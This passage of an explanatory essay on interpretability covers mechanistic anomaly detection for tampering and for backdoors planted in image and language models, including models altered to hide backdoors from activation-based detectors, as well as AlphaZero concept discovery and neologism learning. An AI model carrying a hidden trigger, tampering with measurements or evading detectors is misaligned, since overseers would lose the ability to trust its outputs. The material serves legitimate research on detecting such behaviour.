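Four techniques beat simple baselines on these programs. One of them trains a classifier on cases where tampering only partly worked. If some measurements indicate a diamond and others don't, something like tampering has probably happened. Results varied on the other three datasets. The baselines did better than the new techniques when the task was to find incorrect functions that passed all their tests.

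A second group of experiments began in December 2023, when the research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer as accurately as possible if a prompt started with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb if it started with "Bob". A detector is given easy questions answered as for Alice, and then has to detect when the model answers harder questions as for Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were partly responding to the names themselves. They replaced each name with a set of 16 and kept some names out of the detector's training, which generally made detection harder.

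A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On arithmetic, the best detectors scored between 0.98 and 1. On judging the sentiment of a text, detectors averaged 0.49 for Mistral 7B and 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B, although both models had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked for every model and task.

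Looking more closely at mechanisms didn't reliably help. Some detectors used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, which is closer to ARC's idea than looking only at activations. With the same scoring rule, they averaged 0.850 on Mistral, compared with 0.846 for activations alone, but 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.762.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much better results on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training. For example, a small checkerboard in the corner of any picture might make an image classifier answer "airplane". Their method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the loss on each input rises and falls. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should tend to move together, so an input is suspicious if its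 loss doesn't move with the losses of trusted examples.

On image models, this method scored an average of 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 on the scale Johnston and colleagues used, even when someone had altered the model to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations. The evidence for anything other than backdoors is still preliminary.

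In 2022, ARC recommended backdoors as a clean first problem, but warned that they are more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a tampered camera. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal predictions, since otherwise it would damage them and someone would notice. Tampering may be harder to distinguish this way, because the vault's predictor could use the same knowledge of light and objects to predict an honest video and a faked one. Its loss on both might then depend on much the same weights.

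### What ARC still pursues

In 2022 ARC spent about a third of its research effort on defining explanations and another third on using them to detect anomalies. By 2026, according to Winer, anomaly detection was an optional part of the plan and had been mostly set aside. Winer couldn't say even roughly how it would work and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic.

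In the glider example, ARC's current work on mechanistic estimates corresponds to finding the argument and deriving the 0.004% from it. ARC has largely set aside whether a particular A-B pattern was a glider. It hopes to train a model until the model's estimated rate of catastrophic failure is low enough, which wouldn't require judging each case. But someone still has to define catastrophe so that tampering can't hide one, and Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

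## Handling concepts for which people have no word

The scientists in the glider example had a name for something before they knew what it was. Researchers who study a real network may instead find a unit with a clear effect on the output, look at the inputs that activate it, and have no word for what those inputs have in common.

Sometimes people have never formed the concept but could learn it, as chess players have learned new kinds of plans from computers. In other cases, people can define the concept exactly but still can't use it. For example, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a new word to mean answers that have a higher probability under a stronger model from Google's Gemini family. A computer can check this definition, but someone reading two answers to "How do I get promoted?" would struggle to tell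 which fits it better.

A unit can also have meaning only in combination with other units. Suppose two units each output 1 or −1, and a network represents a lamp as on when they match and off when they differ. If each unit is positive half the time whether or not the lamp is on, we need both outputs to tell whether it is on. Someone labelling units one at a time would never discover that the pair represents the lamp. A new word for either unit wouldn't help, because the label belongs to the pair.

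### Extracting plans from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people could learn but hadn't yet. They described the work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and in a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

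They represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with an inferior line that its search also considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of each line, they look for the v whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The concept must therefore be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the inferior one. For plans that prevent something, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. A v of all zeros would satisfy this, so the two sides must also differ by some margin. Suppose neuron 1's activation is 2 higher in the chosen line at both of two steps, while neuron 2's is 1 higher at one step and 1 lower at the other. The smallest v that works uses neuron 1 alone. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so Schut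 and colleagues narrow the candidates by adding inferior lines that branch off at later moves. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.

In tests on concepts that already had labels, the method could often find the direction for a particular piece being on the board from about ten examples. Pushing the activations along the direction for a known strategic theme could make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, so these directions affect play.

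To find new concepts, the researchers searched positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They then removed most of the candidate concepts in two steps.

The first was a test of *teachability*. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some examples of the concept, and tested it on others. The concept passed only if this training improved the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. The test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Because the student was another version of AlphaZero, a concept that passed could still be hard for a person to learn.

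The other step tested novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it with less error. This requirement removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates would survive both steps.

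There was some reason to expect AlphaZero to have concepts that people lack. In one late layer of its network, activations from 17,184 positions in its own games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games, although the two sets of positions were about equally varied. But an idea that players know can still be rare in human games because they seldom manage to make it work. The novelty test can't distinguish such an idea from one that nobody has had.

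### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

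| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles correctly before teaching to 47% afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before teaching and two of four afterwards.

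The concept is hard to define. Schut and colleagues describe it as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, which could apply to a great deal of good chess, and they acknowledge that the common element in their examples may not be clear. In the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), Schut compares such concepts to the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent but can be partly explained to an English speaker through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". Schut similarly linked AlphaZero's concepts to labelled ones that tend to appear in the same positions. The concept in the bishop puzzle is linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. But 29% of all possible links are present, so a typical concept is linked to a great many others, and its links give only a rough idea of what it means.

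The study had no control group and tested no grandmaster on a concept they hadn't studied, so the grandmasters might have improved just by learning to look for strange, computer-like moves. Schut replies that these players already work with chess programs regularly, and that learning to find such moves would be useful anyway. Both points may be true, but neither would show that the players had learned these particular concepts. A better test would include puzzles from an untaught concept in the final round, to see whether the grandmasters improved less on them.

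Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the later ones weren't systematically easier, but with only four puzzles per concept, chance could have affected the results considerably. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of changes that fits these figures would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 times its standard error, rather than seven times, so the evidence of any improvement is weaker than it appears.

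The scoring could also hide learning. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final-round comments but played something else. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but missed one for the same concept afterwards, because that move gained space instead of winning back a pawn. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that a few of the world's best players can learn to play more like AlphaZero in certain positions, even when nobody can describe the concept in words.

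### Inventing the missing words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for concepts that have none. They argue that a familiar label encourages researchers to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded researchers that what the neuron tracks may differ systematically from what people mean by sentiment. Useful words also have to be general enough to reuse, unlike a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and specific enough to be informative, unlike "thing".

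Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers freeze the rest of the model and train only the new word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contain the word. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

They tried this with Gemma, a family of open models from Google. One new word made Gemma much better at meeting a required length. Another made its answers more varied, which they tested with a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word raised this substantially.

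Both of these words teach a human concept to a model. To teach people a concept from the model, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers out of five and trained a word for the ones it scored highly. When they used this word to ask for "extremely" good answers, the average score was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for a good tiramisu recipe in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and asked for a bad one, it refused to give a recipe. These answers give people a slightly better idea of what Gemma scores highly, though they could have learned much the same by reading the scored answers.

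The later study by Hewitt and colleagues tested seven simple concepts, such as flattery, refusal and short answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36%. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonym for each word closed only 39%.

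After learning a new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it affects models in a way that no English speaker would expect from its meaning.

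Labels written by a language model need careful checking. A model might describe a unit with an ordinary English word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect, and the label could then pass a test on another model while misleading people. A description can also pass the replacement test and still be inaccurate. Gemma described its word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", but a wrong answer can be complete and coherent.

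Every model that will use a new word also has to learn it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites an earlier finding that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance on average.

### Whether people could understand every important concept

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a model's computation depends on it but people fundamentally can't understand it. Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that the algorithms learned by networks that generalise are humanly understandable. In the strong version, people could understand everything important for such a system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the weak version, they could understand most of it. Both versions cover only systems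 within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone defines it, a defender of the conjecture could dismiss any apparent counterexample as outside the class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs at least the weak version of the principle. If most of the concepts a model relies on were alien, researchers could find the right units, test them properly and still be unable to explain the model to anyone. This is a good reason to want the principle to be true, but it isn't evidence for it, and they offer no argument that it is true. They do compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps some minds are similarly universal and can understand any other mind in the same class. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could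 carry out every multiplication in a language model without learning why it gave its answer.

Some of the best evidence for optimism also comes from AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, though it had never seen a human game. Chess itself seems to lead people and networks to some of the same ideas. Curve detectors and clock addition are encouraging for the same reason. However, a search for human concepts can't find any other kind, and researchers are more likely to publish the cases they understood.

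The grandmasters' results extend the evidence to concepts that people may not have had before. But Hewitt and colleagues stress that the learner must be able to grasp a new concept, and the grandmasters were four of the strongest players in the world. Kramnik might be able to learn a concept that almost no one else could understand, and the principle includes no criterion for whose understanding counts.

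ARC failed to explain a network with only 432 parameters, and most of its neurons still have no good label. Hewitt and colleagues point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and nobody knows how to reason about why. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people. These examples don't establish that any concept is alien, because a merely difficult concept would look the same until someone understood it. Nor does the failure of 97.6% of AlphaZero's candidate concepts on the teachability test, since that test involved no people.

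### Explanations that only an algorithm can read

Christiano's bet that every regularity has an explanation doesn't depend on explanatory optimism, because ARC's explanations only have to be usable by an algorithm. Such explanations might exist for every network even if most of the network's concepts were alien to people. This is why ARC wrote that its approach might not deserve the name "interpretability".

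People would still need a reason to trust an explanation they couldn't read. The compact proofs for the network that finds the largest of four numbers provide one, because people need to check only the general argument and can leave the calculation to a computer. ARC's mechanistic estimates come without a proof, but researchers can compare them with sampling results for common events before relying on them for rare ones. If an estimate for a rare event were wrong, though, reading the explanation wouldn't help anyone find the mistake.

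An accurate failure rate might be all someone needs to decide whether to use a model. But it wouldn't address Ayonrinde and Jaburi's worry that people could live in a world "built by knowledge that no human understands", and a chess player couldn't learn from it why the bishop should go to g5 first.

The comparison with translation works less well here, because a dictionary needs words on both sides. Neither of the two units that represent the lamp could have a useful dictionary entry on its own, yet the rule "on if they match" fully explains how the network uses them. One could also work out from AlphaZero's weights how strengthening a direction would change its choice of move, without finding a name for that direction.

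If the SmartVault's predictor has no variable for "diamond", a direct translator can try to build the concept from the predictor's other variables. But if the predictor tracks something that people have no word for, nobody will think to ask the reporter about it, so even a perfect direct translator could leave it unmentioned. A complete explanation of the predictor's output would still have to account for it if it affected the video.
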